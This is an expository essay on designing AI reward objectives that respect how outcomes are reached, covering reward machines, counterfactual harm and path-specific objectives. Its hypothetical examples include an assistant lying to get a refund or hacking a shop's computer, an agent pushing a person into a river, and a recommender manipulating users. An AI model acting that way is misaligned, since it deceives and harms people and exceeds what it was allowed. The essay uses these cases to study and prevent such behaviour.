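The reward is Markov if we treat each combination of an ordinary state and a memory state as one larger state, so standard learning algorithms still work. The agent also needs access to the memory state. For a customer like Cora, the assistant should withdraw the claim if it has lied and pursue it if it has been honest. If it can observe only "Claim pending", it can't tell which to do.

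In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot earns a point for bringing coffee to an office only if it breaks no decorations on the way. A score based on delivery alone would be the same whether the robot smashed a vase or went around it.

Adding memory makes the learning problem larger. With 1,000 ordinary states, keeping track of ten yes-or-no facts requires 1,024 memory states and produces more than a million combinations. Simple algorithms learn about each combination separately, so a robot that reaches the office without coffee learns only that this was a bad way to get coffee, and nothing about how to find the office later.

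Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this burden by using each experience several times. After every step, their algorithm calculates what the reward would have been in each memory state and learns from all of these results. It did better than plain learning in all their experiments. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points, and plain learning had found nothing better than random behavior after 30 million steps and three days of computing. Their algorithm needs more computation per step because it has more results to learn from.

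They also tried dividing the task into stages and rewarding the robot for finishing each stage quickly. It learned faster at first but often settled on a worse route. For example, it went to the nearest coffee station even when a more distant one would have made the whole trip shorter.

A reward machine can distinguish no lies, one lie, and two or more, but its finite memory prevents it from counting lies without limit. It can give every lie the same penalty, which requires no counting, but it can't keep raising the penalty with each further lie. Someone also has to define and detect the events, and a grader may not be able to tell whether a claim was false.

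More recent work relaxes some of these requirements. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) learns the machine from data when nobody can say which past events affect the reward. This could help a customer who rates her assistant sensibly but can't explain her ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) handles rewards that vary by chance, which the original machines can't represent because they give a fixed number each time. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the machine and lets rewards depend on everything the agent has observed and done. It measures success against the best policy that can use the whole history.

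An agent can also try to learn what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks that reward the agent for the events it needs to remember from tasks that don't. The refund machine is of the second, harder kind, because the false claim earns 0 when it happens and matters only later.

Memory of earlier attempts can be useful even if no single attempt needs it. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that make several attempts and keep only the best score. In its example, a safe option scores ½ but sometimes fails, and a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. With two attempts, a good plan is to start with the safe option, then try the risky one if the safe one succeeded or repeat the safe one if it failed. If the safe option fails 20% of the time, this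 plan averages 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the best plan that doesn't depend on the first result.

Most language-model agents read the whole conversation so far. If we treat that transcript as the state, a Markov reward can depend on anything in it, and the example of the two clerks is no longer a problem. But learning is then difficult because there are so many different states. With only two possible actions at each step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 actions. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on history partly because the number of histories grows so fast.

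### When a Markov reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when this is true of a Markov reward. They considered a person's preferences over lotteries whose prizes are complete histories, and proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the axioms of expected utility theory: completeness (she either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them), transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

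The first four axioms are enough to give every history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility it brings. For the customer who objects only to profiting from a lie, the reward for a payment is 10 after an honest claim and 6 after a false one. But this reward depends on earlier steps, and computing it may require remembering all of them. The fifth axiom removes that requirement, because it implies that the utility of a step t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), where r(t) is a Markov reward and u(h) is the utility of h on its own.

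Someone can care about how an outcome is reached without rejecting any of the axioms. A customer who subtracts four points for each lie satisfies them all, with r(lie) = −4 and γ(lie) = 1. A customer who objects only to profiting from a lie can satisfy them too. If r(lie) = 0 and γ(lie) = 0.6, a refund after a lie is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and a refusal is still worth 0. The earlier proof that no Markov reward could express this preference assumed the same discount after every step, but here lying changes the discount on later rewards.

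The record is crude because one lie would reduce the value of everything that follows by 40%, including an honest refund from a different shop the next week. A customer who wants the lie to count only against the money it brought in has to reject the fifth axiom.

Cora has to reject it too, because cheating reverses her preference between winning and losing, and multiplying a difference by zero or a positive number can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues connect the fifth axiom to a simpler "memoryless" condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Under this condition, a shared first step never changes how a person ranks what comes after it. If γ can be zero or any positive number, the axiom and the memoryless condition are equivalent for anyone who satisfies the first four axioms. The memoryless condition is close to Sandbu's process-separability, with the first step as the process and lotteries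 in place of guaranteed results.

Other objections to routes conflict with other axioms. Refusing any chance of a lie violates continuity, as we saw earlier. The customer who tolerates lies in up to 10% of claims violates independence, because mixing both options with the same third lottery reverses her preference. She prefers an honest claim to a certain lie, but if each is given a 10% chance, with a 90% chance of an honest claim, she prefers the mixture that includes the lie. Someone who cares whether her assistant would break in if a shop refused, even though the shop never does, violates none of the five axioms. She rejects a background assumption that two policies are equally good if they always lead to the same histories.

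A record of the past helps Cora because it makes winning after cheating a different step from winning after a fair race, so the two can have different rewards. It doesn't help the customer with the 10% limit, since no expected-utility score can represent her preferences, even over complete histories. Her designer has to keep separate totals for lies and money during training, and Skalse and Abate note that algorithms for such constraints already exist.

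## Objections that depend on what would have happened otherwise

A reward machine can record a lie because the lie happened, but some objections are about events that never happened, which no record of the past can include. Suppose a man dies after a doctor treats him, and his sister tells the doctor, "You killed a patient who would have lived." The hospital's records may show the drug, the dose, the allergic reaction and the time of death, but they can't show whether he would have lived without the drug.

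The refund customer can test whether her assistant would break into a shop that refused her a refund, but nobody can rerun the brother's illness without the drug to see what would have happened.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% of patients survive with either treatment, an agent that cares only about survival has no reason to prefer one. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favor treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. They cite no survey of doctors, but the preference is easy to understand.

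To calculate the harm, they build a causal model with three facts about each patient, all independent of one another. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they would recover untreated. Two in five are resistant to treatment 1, and one in five is allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust (0.4 × 0.5 = 20%), and the disease would have killed all of them anyway. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy, and half of those patients are robust. For every 100 patients, the model gives these results:

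| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

If a life counts as 1 and a death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both treatments raise survival by 0.3 (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1). Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over a baseline always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

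A clinical trial would not reveal the numbers in the table, because each patient either gets a treatment or doesn't. The trial shows only that 50% survive without treatment and 80% with it. Suppose a treatment kills k patients in every 100 who would otherwise have lived. They are among the 20 who die, so k can be anything from 0, if all 20 would have died anyway, to 20, if all would have lived. The number saved is always 30 + k. A trial therefore can't distinguish the two treatments, since for both of them the data only put the harm between 0 and 0.2 and the benefit between 0.3 and 0.5.

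More detailed records, such as autopsies, could establish that a patient died of the allergy and not of the disease, but not that he would have survived the disease. A test for robustness before treatment would show which patients would have lived without it. If 20% of robust patients died on treatment 2, the harm would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Without such a test, calculating the harm requires an assumption about how the allergy and robustness are related. The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that they are independent.

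### A penalty for harm

Richens and colleagues define the counterfactual harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

1. Start with what the agent did and what happened.
2. Use the causal model to work out how likely each result would have been under the default action, given everything that did happen.
3. For each of those results, note how much better off the person would have been. If she would have been no better off, note zero.
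4. Average these amounts, weighted by their probabilities.

A patient who dies on treatment 2 had a 50% chance of being robust, so the harm in his case is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die on this treatment, the expected harm before anyone takes it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The harm-penalized score is U − λh, where U is the person's utility, h is the harm, and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Treatment 1 averages 0.8 whatever λ is, and treatment 2 averages 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favors treatment 1. But if treatment 2 were the only one available, an agent with λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated, because 0.8 − 0.1λ would be less than 0.5, the average without treatment. For every 100 patients, it would let 40 die of the disease whom treatment 2 would have saved, to avoid killing 10 others.

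Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return that averages 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the 80 dollars. An assistant that maximizes her average return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of 100 dollars into a loss of 2,000. An assistant that also subtracts a penalty for variance either enlarges the investment or cancels it, whatever the size of the penalty. It never makes the trade, because the extra 10 dollars don't reduce the variance.

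If the default is to leave the investment alone, the trade can't harm Alice, and an assistant with enough aversion to harm (λ above about 12) will choose it. A designer who already knew about the trade could simply reward it. Richens and colleagues accept this but argue that such fixes fail when circumstances change.

### Why a fixed score on events can fail

A factual objective is a score computed only from the circumstances, what the agent did and what happened, not from what would have happened otherwise. Survival, profit, customer ratings and the usual rewards in reinforcement learning are all factual objectives. A factual objective can discourage treatment 2 by subtracting more for a death after treatment 2 than for a death after treatment 1. This works as long as treatment 2 is the one that kills people who would otherwise have lived.

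Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that, for every factual objective, the environment can change in such a way that an agent maximizing that objective may choose strictly harmful actions. The two treatments can illustrate the central idea of the proof if we add a second world in which the columns of the table are swapped, so that treatment 1 kills 10 patients in 100 who would have lived and treatment 2 kills none.

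1. In the first world, the objective must give treatment 1 a higher average score than treatment 2. A tie is not enough, because the agent could then choose either.
2. In the second world, it must give treatment 2 a higher average score.
3. In both worlds, 80% of patients survive on each treatment. The objective depends only on the treatment and the result, so its averages are the same in both.
4. It therefore fails in at least one of the two worlds.

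Retraining doesn't help, because the agent sees the same data in both worlds. It could treat a million patients and still find 80% survival on both treatments.

The theorem requires the person to care enough about results. More exactly, there must be a default and two other actions such that, for any two of the three, the best result of one is better for her than the worst result of the other. A patient meets this condition if she would rather live on any of the treatments than die on one she likes better. Richens and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the result.

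The proof only covers agents choosing between actions other than the default. An objective that always gave the highest score to doing nothing would avoid the proof's conclusion, because the default can't be harmful compared with itself. But an agent with that objective would let half its patients die.

The theorem shows that a bad environment exists for each objective, but not that any agent is likely to encounter one. It also keeps the objective fixed. A clinician who learned that the allergy now affected treatment 1 could change how she scores deaths, and the theorem does not imply that this would fail.

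The comparison with harm-averse agents is also somewhat uneven. Richens and colleagues prove that the harm-penalized score never leads to needless harm in any environment, but the proof assumes the agent has the correct causal model of each one. An agent that had to learn the model from trial data alone couldn't tell the two worlds apart either. For such cases, they suggest penalizing the greatest harm consistent with the data. This keeps harm within the designer's limit, but the greatest possible harm is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent is again indifferent between them. With λ = 2, it would score each treatment at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and leave everyone untreated, even in the world where treatment 1 harms nobody.

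### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a published model, based on randomized trials, of how the daily dose affects symptoms. They took no drug as the default and left out side effects, so the drug harms a patient only if her symptoms improve less than they would have without it.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams. A somewhat lower dose cuts the expected harm by 90% and reduces the average improvement by only 2%. Halving the expected harm reduces the average improvement by only 0.2%.

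The amounts of harm behind these percentages are tiny. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the average improvement at 19.3 milligrams is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about one patient in 240 does worse than she would have without the drug. The lower dose gives up 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 45.

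The calculation also assumes that each patient's sensitivity to the drug is the same at every dose, and that the other random influences on her symptoms would have been the same without the drug. The trials can't confirm these assumptions, because no patient can take two different doses, or a dose and no dose, at the same time. The assumptions could be wrong even if the model predicted the average effect of every dose perfectly.

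### Harmful compared with what?

The harm of an action can change with the default, even when the action and its result stay the same. Suppose a patient with the disease gets no treatment and dies. If a passing stranger decided not to treat him, the natural default is no treatment, and the stranger's harm is zero. If a doctor left him untreated although the guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1. That treatment would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the doctor's harm is 0.6.

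Philosophers call this the problem of distinguishing harm from failure to benefit. Their usual example is someone who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say she harmed him. If she were a shop assistant keeping clubs he had already paid for, we would say she had harmed him. Richens and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing the default. They compare the default to the control group in a drug trial, which researchers also have to choose before they can say how well the drug works.

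That is a reasonable answer for a researcher with a particular question, but a designer has to choose a default before the agent acts, which partly means judging what people are entitled to expect. In the refund case, suppose we want to measure how much the assistant's lie harms a shop that would have paid an honest claim. If the default is an honest claim, the harm is zero, because the shop would have paid 200 dollars anyway. If the default is no claim, the harm is 200 dollars, but an honest claim would be just as harmful. Neither default explains what is wrong with the lie. A customer who objects to lying as such would do better with a factual objective that subtracts points for lies.

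Preemption is a problem for the basic definition of harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left them alone. Courts handle such cases by asking which cause took effect first. Richens and colleagues instead measure harm along only some of the causal paths from an action to its result. They hold Eve's behavior fixed as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have his clubs.

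But the modeler now has to decide which paths to count. In one example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob to spare him the pain. They represent both cases with the same causal model, but they think Alice harms Bob only in the first, so they hold Eve's behavior fixed there and let it vary in the second. Their reason is that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would otherwise have done. That seems right, but the model doesn't include Alice's reasons, so someone who had only the model couldn't know which calculation to use.

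### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to this freedom to choose paths and build a theory of causation into the definition instead. On their account, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The result is worse for her than a default level of well-being.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this result rather than a better one.

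To test the second condition, we may hold any other facts fixed as they actually were. For example, Franz, the SS officer, harmed the prisoner he tortured to death. If we hold fixed the fact that Hans did not torture the prisoner, the prisoner would have lived had Franz stayed at home.

Beckers and colleagues use a level of well-being as the default, rather than an action. They think this explains why a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They also criticize Richens and colleagues' use of default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, which is hard to believe. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a basis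 for comparison and need not be the recommended action. If the default is to give no drug, the doctor did harm the patient.

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The cars will collide within 8 seconds, but the manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to take over. So instead of alerting its driver, Bob, the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. If not being injured is the default, the car harmed Bob. The manufacturer can answer that the only alternative was worse, and Beckers and colleagues have a separate category, "strict harm", that excludes such cases. Bob thinks he could have avoided both the other car and the fence if his car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the harm was strict. The definition shows that the two sides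 disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

Richens and colleagues reply with another case. A soldier is drowning, and his officer, who has a duty to help, does nothing. An enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out to help, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer's failure to act harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire. Richens and colleagues find this implausible, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

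This is a strong counterexample because the same reasoning gave the right answer in the case of Franz. The obvious difference is that Franz killed someone while the officer let someone die, but that distinction is not basic to either definition. Beckers and colleagues could insist that the officer failed in his duty, which is true, but people can fail in their duties without harming anyone.

The two definitions also disagree about the original treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, the quantitative version of the rival theory, presented in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), compares each action with the best alternative for each patient. Out of 100 patients, 20 die on treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved the 16 of them without the allergy. Treatment 2 also kills 20, and treatment 1 would have saved 16 of them. If we simply add up these cases, the treatments are equally harmful.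 This result makes sense for a doctor who could have known which treatment suited each patient, but it doesn't capture the thought that treatment 2 kills people and treatment 1 does not.

Checking every alternative and every combination of fixed facts can also take an impractical amount of computation. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug model allows infinitely many doses.

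### Deciding by results that nobody can observe

Some statisticians think doctors should not use counterfactual harm at all. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". They say a doctor should find the chance of recovery with and without treatment for patients like the one she is treating, and choose the option with the higher chance. If every doctor does this, as many patients recover as the available information allows, and fewer recover if doctors follow a rule that sometimes leads to a different choice.

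Their main target is Mueller and Pearl (2022), who argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that we can learn more about individuals by combining data from trials and ordinary practice than from trials alone. In one of the paper's examples, 49% of men in a trial recover if they take a drug, and 21% recover if they don't. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and the recovery rate is 70% both for them and for the men who decline it.

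Of all men, 70% × 70% = 49% would choose the drug and recover on it. Since only 49% recover when every man takes the drug, the men who would decline it never recover on it. Similarly, 30% × 70% = 21% of all men would decline the drug and recover without it. Since only 21% recover when no man takes it, the men who would choose it never recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%.

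Dawid and Senn imagine a doctor who knows this and counts harm three times as heavily as benefit. Since 3 × 21 is more than 49, she treats no men, and 21% recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. They also note that the men who want the drug are the ones who need it, and the others should avoid it, so 70% would recover if the doctor let each man choose.

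Mueller and Pearl were therefore right that the extra data are valuable, but a doctor can use them without giving extra weight to harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prove that data from ordinary practice raise the minimum possible harm exactly when they would also improve the decisions of a doctor who knows what her patients want and cares only about actual results. Dawid and Senn doubt that real data will often be good enough, because volunteers in a trial usually differ from other patients. In one large arthritis study, patients differed in important ways even between two groups of centers with nearly identical protocols.

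Sarvet and Stensrud also offer a definition of harm that doesn't depend on what would have happened to an individual patient otherwise. A doctor harms a patient if she chooses a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what she knows about him. On this definition, neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 does harm compared with no treatment. This fits medical practice, in which doctors may prescribe a new drug that does as well as the old one on average, even if some patients would have done better on the old one.

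Sarvet and Stensrud warn that if a policymaker gives extra weight to counterfactual harm, then "in general, more people will die". Supporters can reply that not all deaths are equally bad. People who refuse to push a man off a footbridge also accept that more people will die, and we don't usually think this alone refutes them. But the man on the footbridge gains nothing from the push, while treatment 2 might save the same patient it puts at risk. Before treatment, when he doesn't know whether he is allergic, his chance of survival is 80% with treatment 2 and 50% without it. He would presumably choose the treatment, as the child in Baron's example would choose the vaccine. This makes it hard to justify an aversion to harm that leaves such patients untreated. Using harm to choose between treatments with equal survival rates is much easier to defend, because it doesn't lead to more deaths.

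Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, respond to Mueller and Pearl's claim that rational people should not ignore counterfactuals. They argue that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. If so, the dispute matters mainly when considering harm and considering average results favor different decisions.

Critics have also tried to show that giving extra weight to harm is incoherent. In one example, a player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the guns' results are independent, and she gives half as much weight to being saved by choosing the second gun as to being saved by choosing the first. The probability that she would survive the first gun but not the second is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The probability that she would survive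 the second but not the first is 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, which she counts as 3/42, so she chooses the first gun even though it is more likely to kill her.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* answers by applying the same numbers to a judge's decision about arrested people awaiting trial. If she releases them, 5 in 6 commit no new crime. If she demands cash bail, 6 in 7 commit none. Bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people but leads to one for 12% who would not otherwise have been arrested. A judge who is especially reluctant to cause harm through state power could reasonably prefer release. The weights are absurd for the roulette player because she has no reason to care which gun saves her. The paper also proves that such preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory if each outcome includes what would have happened under the alternatives, just as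 a finer description of the outcomes restores consistency in the case of the mother and her coin.

Comparing treatments in pairs can still cause trouble. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patients, who would live for the following numbers of years:

| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Treatment C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

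With three treatments, A, B and C, switching from A to B can leave two thirds of patients worse off, and so can switching from B to C or from C back to A. If we always prefer whichever of two treatments harms fewer people compared with the other, we prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with almost the same title as Richens and colleagues' paper, makes this kind of objection with three treatments for tuberculosis. The objection doesn't affect Richens and colleagues' harm-penalized score, which compares every treatment with the same default and so gives each a single number, but it is another reason the choice of default matters.

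Dawid and Senn's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about what would have happened. If recovery is partly a matter of chance, it may be neither true nor false that the brother would have lived without the drug. His sister could then say only that the doctor took away his chance of living. One proposal is to average over this chance before assigning utilities, but *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that, under mild conditions, this leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility function, so the special concern about harm disappears. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) looks for a compromise between Pearl and Dawid on what counterfactuals mean in a nondeterministic world.

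Even if the facts exist, anyone who gives extra weight to harm will need more than trial data. Sarvet and Stensrud report that trials are enough to calculate the average value of a counterfactual preference only if the preference satisfies a condition that Ang Li and Judea Pearl call "gain equality". If treatment makes no difference to the value assigned to outcomes for patients who would live either way or die either way, the condition requires that killing someone who would have lived count as much as failing to save someone who would have died. Supporters of counterfactual harm understand "first, do no harm" to mean that the killing counts for more. A doctor who accepts that principle has to rely on a causal model or use upper and lower limits. Statisticians are still working on those limits, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends the work to harm along particular causal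 paths.

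## Writing the causal path into an agent's objective

Designers can use causal paths to decide what an agent gets credit for, as well as to measure the harm it did. A designer who objects to one path to a result can calculate the agent's score as if the agent's actions had no effect through that path, so the agent gains nothing by using it. Farquhar and colleagues call such scores path-specific objectives. They had in mind cases like their example of a recommendation system that makes its users more predictable.

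They call something "delicate" if it is hard to say what state we want it in and deliberate influence could easily do damage. Political beliefs are delicate because it may be wrong to write down which beliefs are best and reward a machine for spreading them. A market price can be delicate because the law may forbid moving it on purpose. The mechanism that calculates the reward is delicate too, since an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for altering it.

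### The person on the path

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can push him in, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. The causal diagram has two branches:

```
Take the long way --> Reward
Push --> Person's position --> Short way open --> Reward
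```

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The second branch is such a chain. To remove the incentive, the designer takes four steps:

1. Draw the diagram and mark the person's position as delicate.
2. Choose a default, and work out where the person would be under it. Here he simply stays on the path.
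3. Calculate the reward for each plan with his position held at that value, whatever the agent does.
4. Train the agent to maximize this score.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with the person held on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes, while an agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer could get the same result by deducting 11 points for a push. Their method is for cases where designers can't write such a penalty because they can't say which changes are bad.

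The designer needs to know in advance the diagram, the delicate variable and the value that variable would have by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate that value. The most principled is to simulate a default policy she trusts and see what happens to the variable. If she can't do that, she can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze it at its present value.

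Experiments alone can't determine the score, except for effects within a single step. The score combines a world in which the agent pushes with the position the person would have had if the agent hadn't pushed, and nobody can run both. A simulator can calculate both, so the method suits agents trained in simulation.

### Using something and affecting it

This agent has no reason to push the person out of its way, but it could still knock him over for some other reason. Suppose a third route is worth 2 points, and on it the agent bumps him into the river as it hurries past. The 2 points don't depend on where he ends up, so holding his position fixed doesn't lower them. The agent now prefers this route to the long way and, like the tactical bomber, does harm as a side effect.

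A penalty for any change in his position would rule out the third route. But if he were about to walk away of his own accord, the penalty would give the agent a reason to keep him there. The path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to move him or to hold him in place.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After such a push it took the short way, because the calculation starts afresh from wherever the person is now. They think this is often what we want, since going the long way wouldn't get him out of the river. The refund customer who objects only to profiting from a lie might disagree, because the agent is profiting from its own push.

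Her case also shows that the result depends on which variables the designer marks as delicate. Suppose the designer marks as delicate the employee's belief about whether the goods were damaged, and the default is to send nothing. With that belief held at "undamaged", a false report of damage earns nothing, while an honest claim about late delivery still earns 200 dollars. But breaking into the shop's computer also earns 200 dollars, because that route doesn't pass through anyone's belief. The designer has to mark access to the computer as delicate too.

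If the goods really were damaged, an honest report would also earn no reward, because it works through the same belief as the lie did. She could fix this by changing the default to an honest report, which would hold the belief fixed at the one the employee would have if she knew the truth. Honest reports would then earn a reward, and lies still wouldn't. But the assistant would have no reason to explain the damage well, since its score would be calculated as if the employee already understood it.

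Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a point per click, and users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

The preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being dropped. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable because they already withstand competing pressures. I doubt this is safe to assume for a system that picks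 what people read all day. They themselves discuss a user who would be radicalized by the content that interests him most.

### Penalizing what the agent caused

Some objections are to side effects. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) describes Albert, who gets 10 points for camping at a safe spot or 20 for camping at an unsafe one that is easier to reach. Camping at the unsafe spot burns down the forest, and Albert loses 100 points if the forest burns, whoever starts the fire. A pyromaniac will burn it down if Albert doesn't. Albert's total is −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he doesn't, so an ordinary agent learns to start the fire.

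A path-specific objective wouldn't help here. Albert doesn't use the fire for anything, so if we hold the state of the forest fixed, the unsafe spot is still worth 10 points more. Herlau instead changes who pays for the fire:

1. The designer supplies a causal model in which the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely or the pyromaniac strikes.
2. If the forest burns, the method lists the actual causes. Unsafe camping counts as one because, had the pyromaniac stayed at home, the forest would have burned with it and not without it.
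3. For each cause, the method calculates the agent's blame, a number from 0 to 1. This is the proportion by which the agent shortened the time until that cause occurred, compared with the action that would have delayed it longest.
4. The agent loses 100 points multiplied by the largest of these numbers.

The second step gives the same verdict as courts do when fires merge. In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of striking at each time step. The trained agents' blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Safe camping was therefore worth about 10 points and unsafe camping about 20 − 99 = −79, and the agents camped safely.

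Herlau accepts that other changes to the reward could have produced the same behavior, and argues only that such changes should be based on an analysis of causes. The agent learns which events it can influence, but the designer has to supply the causal model and specify how events in the environment set the model's variables, which is easy for a toy forest.

The blame formula also goes beyond the principle that we are to blame only for what we cause. Suppose Albert could phone a ranger, who would delay the pyromaniac's fire from step 10 to step 100. If he doesn't phone, his blame for the fire is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9, although he did nothing to start it. Many people would want him to phone, but someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it would blame him much less for this than for burning the forest himself.

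*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to rules that have exceptions. Its method checks whether the agent or outside events caused an exception to apply, and counts this against the agent only if the agent caused it. An assistant that is allowed to contact the manager only after an employee has refused a claim would then have less to gain from provoking a refusal.

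### Which results an agent intends

Herlau leaves intention to future work. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) had already defined it by what the agent would do if the result were guaranteed. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

More exactly, an agent that performs an action intends to affect a variable if two conditions hold. First, if the variable were guaranteed to take the value that the action gives it, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent. If the agent has several reasons for acting, this condition may require guaranteeing the values of several variables together. Second, no smaller set of guarantees would be enough, which excludes irrelevant results. The agent intends a particular value of the variable if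 it also thought that value possible and no other possible value would be better for it.

In the trolley case called Loop, the trolley stops only because it hits a worker on the side track. If the bystander loses 10 points for each death and 1 point for pulling the lever, pulling it scores −11 and doing nothing scores −50.

- If the trolley were guaranteed to hit the worker, doing nothing would score −10, because the trolley would stop and only he would die. That beats −11, so the bystander intends the collision.
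- If only the worker's death were guaranteed, doing nothing would score −60, because the trolley would go on to kill the five. So the bystander does not intend his death.

This follows Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own analysis. They add that if the model uses a single variable for the collision and the death, the bystander does intend the death. Whether the definition treats harm used as a means as intended therefore depends on how finely the modeler divides events. Defenders of double effect have long had the same difficulty with harms that are very close to the means.

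The refund case can be divided in the same way. The assistant needs the employee to believe that the goods were damaged, but it would achieve its goal just as well if they really had been. If the causal model has one variable for what she believes and another for whether she is deceived, the assistant intends the belief but not the deception. A customer who objects to lying would want the modeler to combine the two into a single variable.

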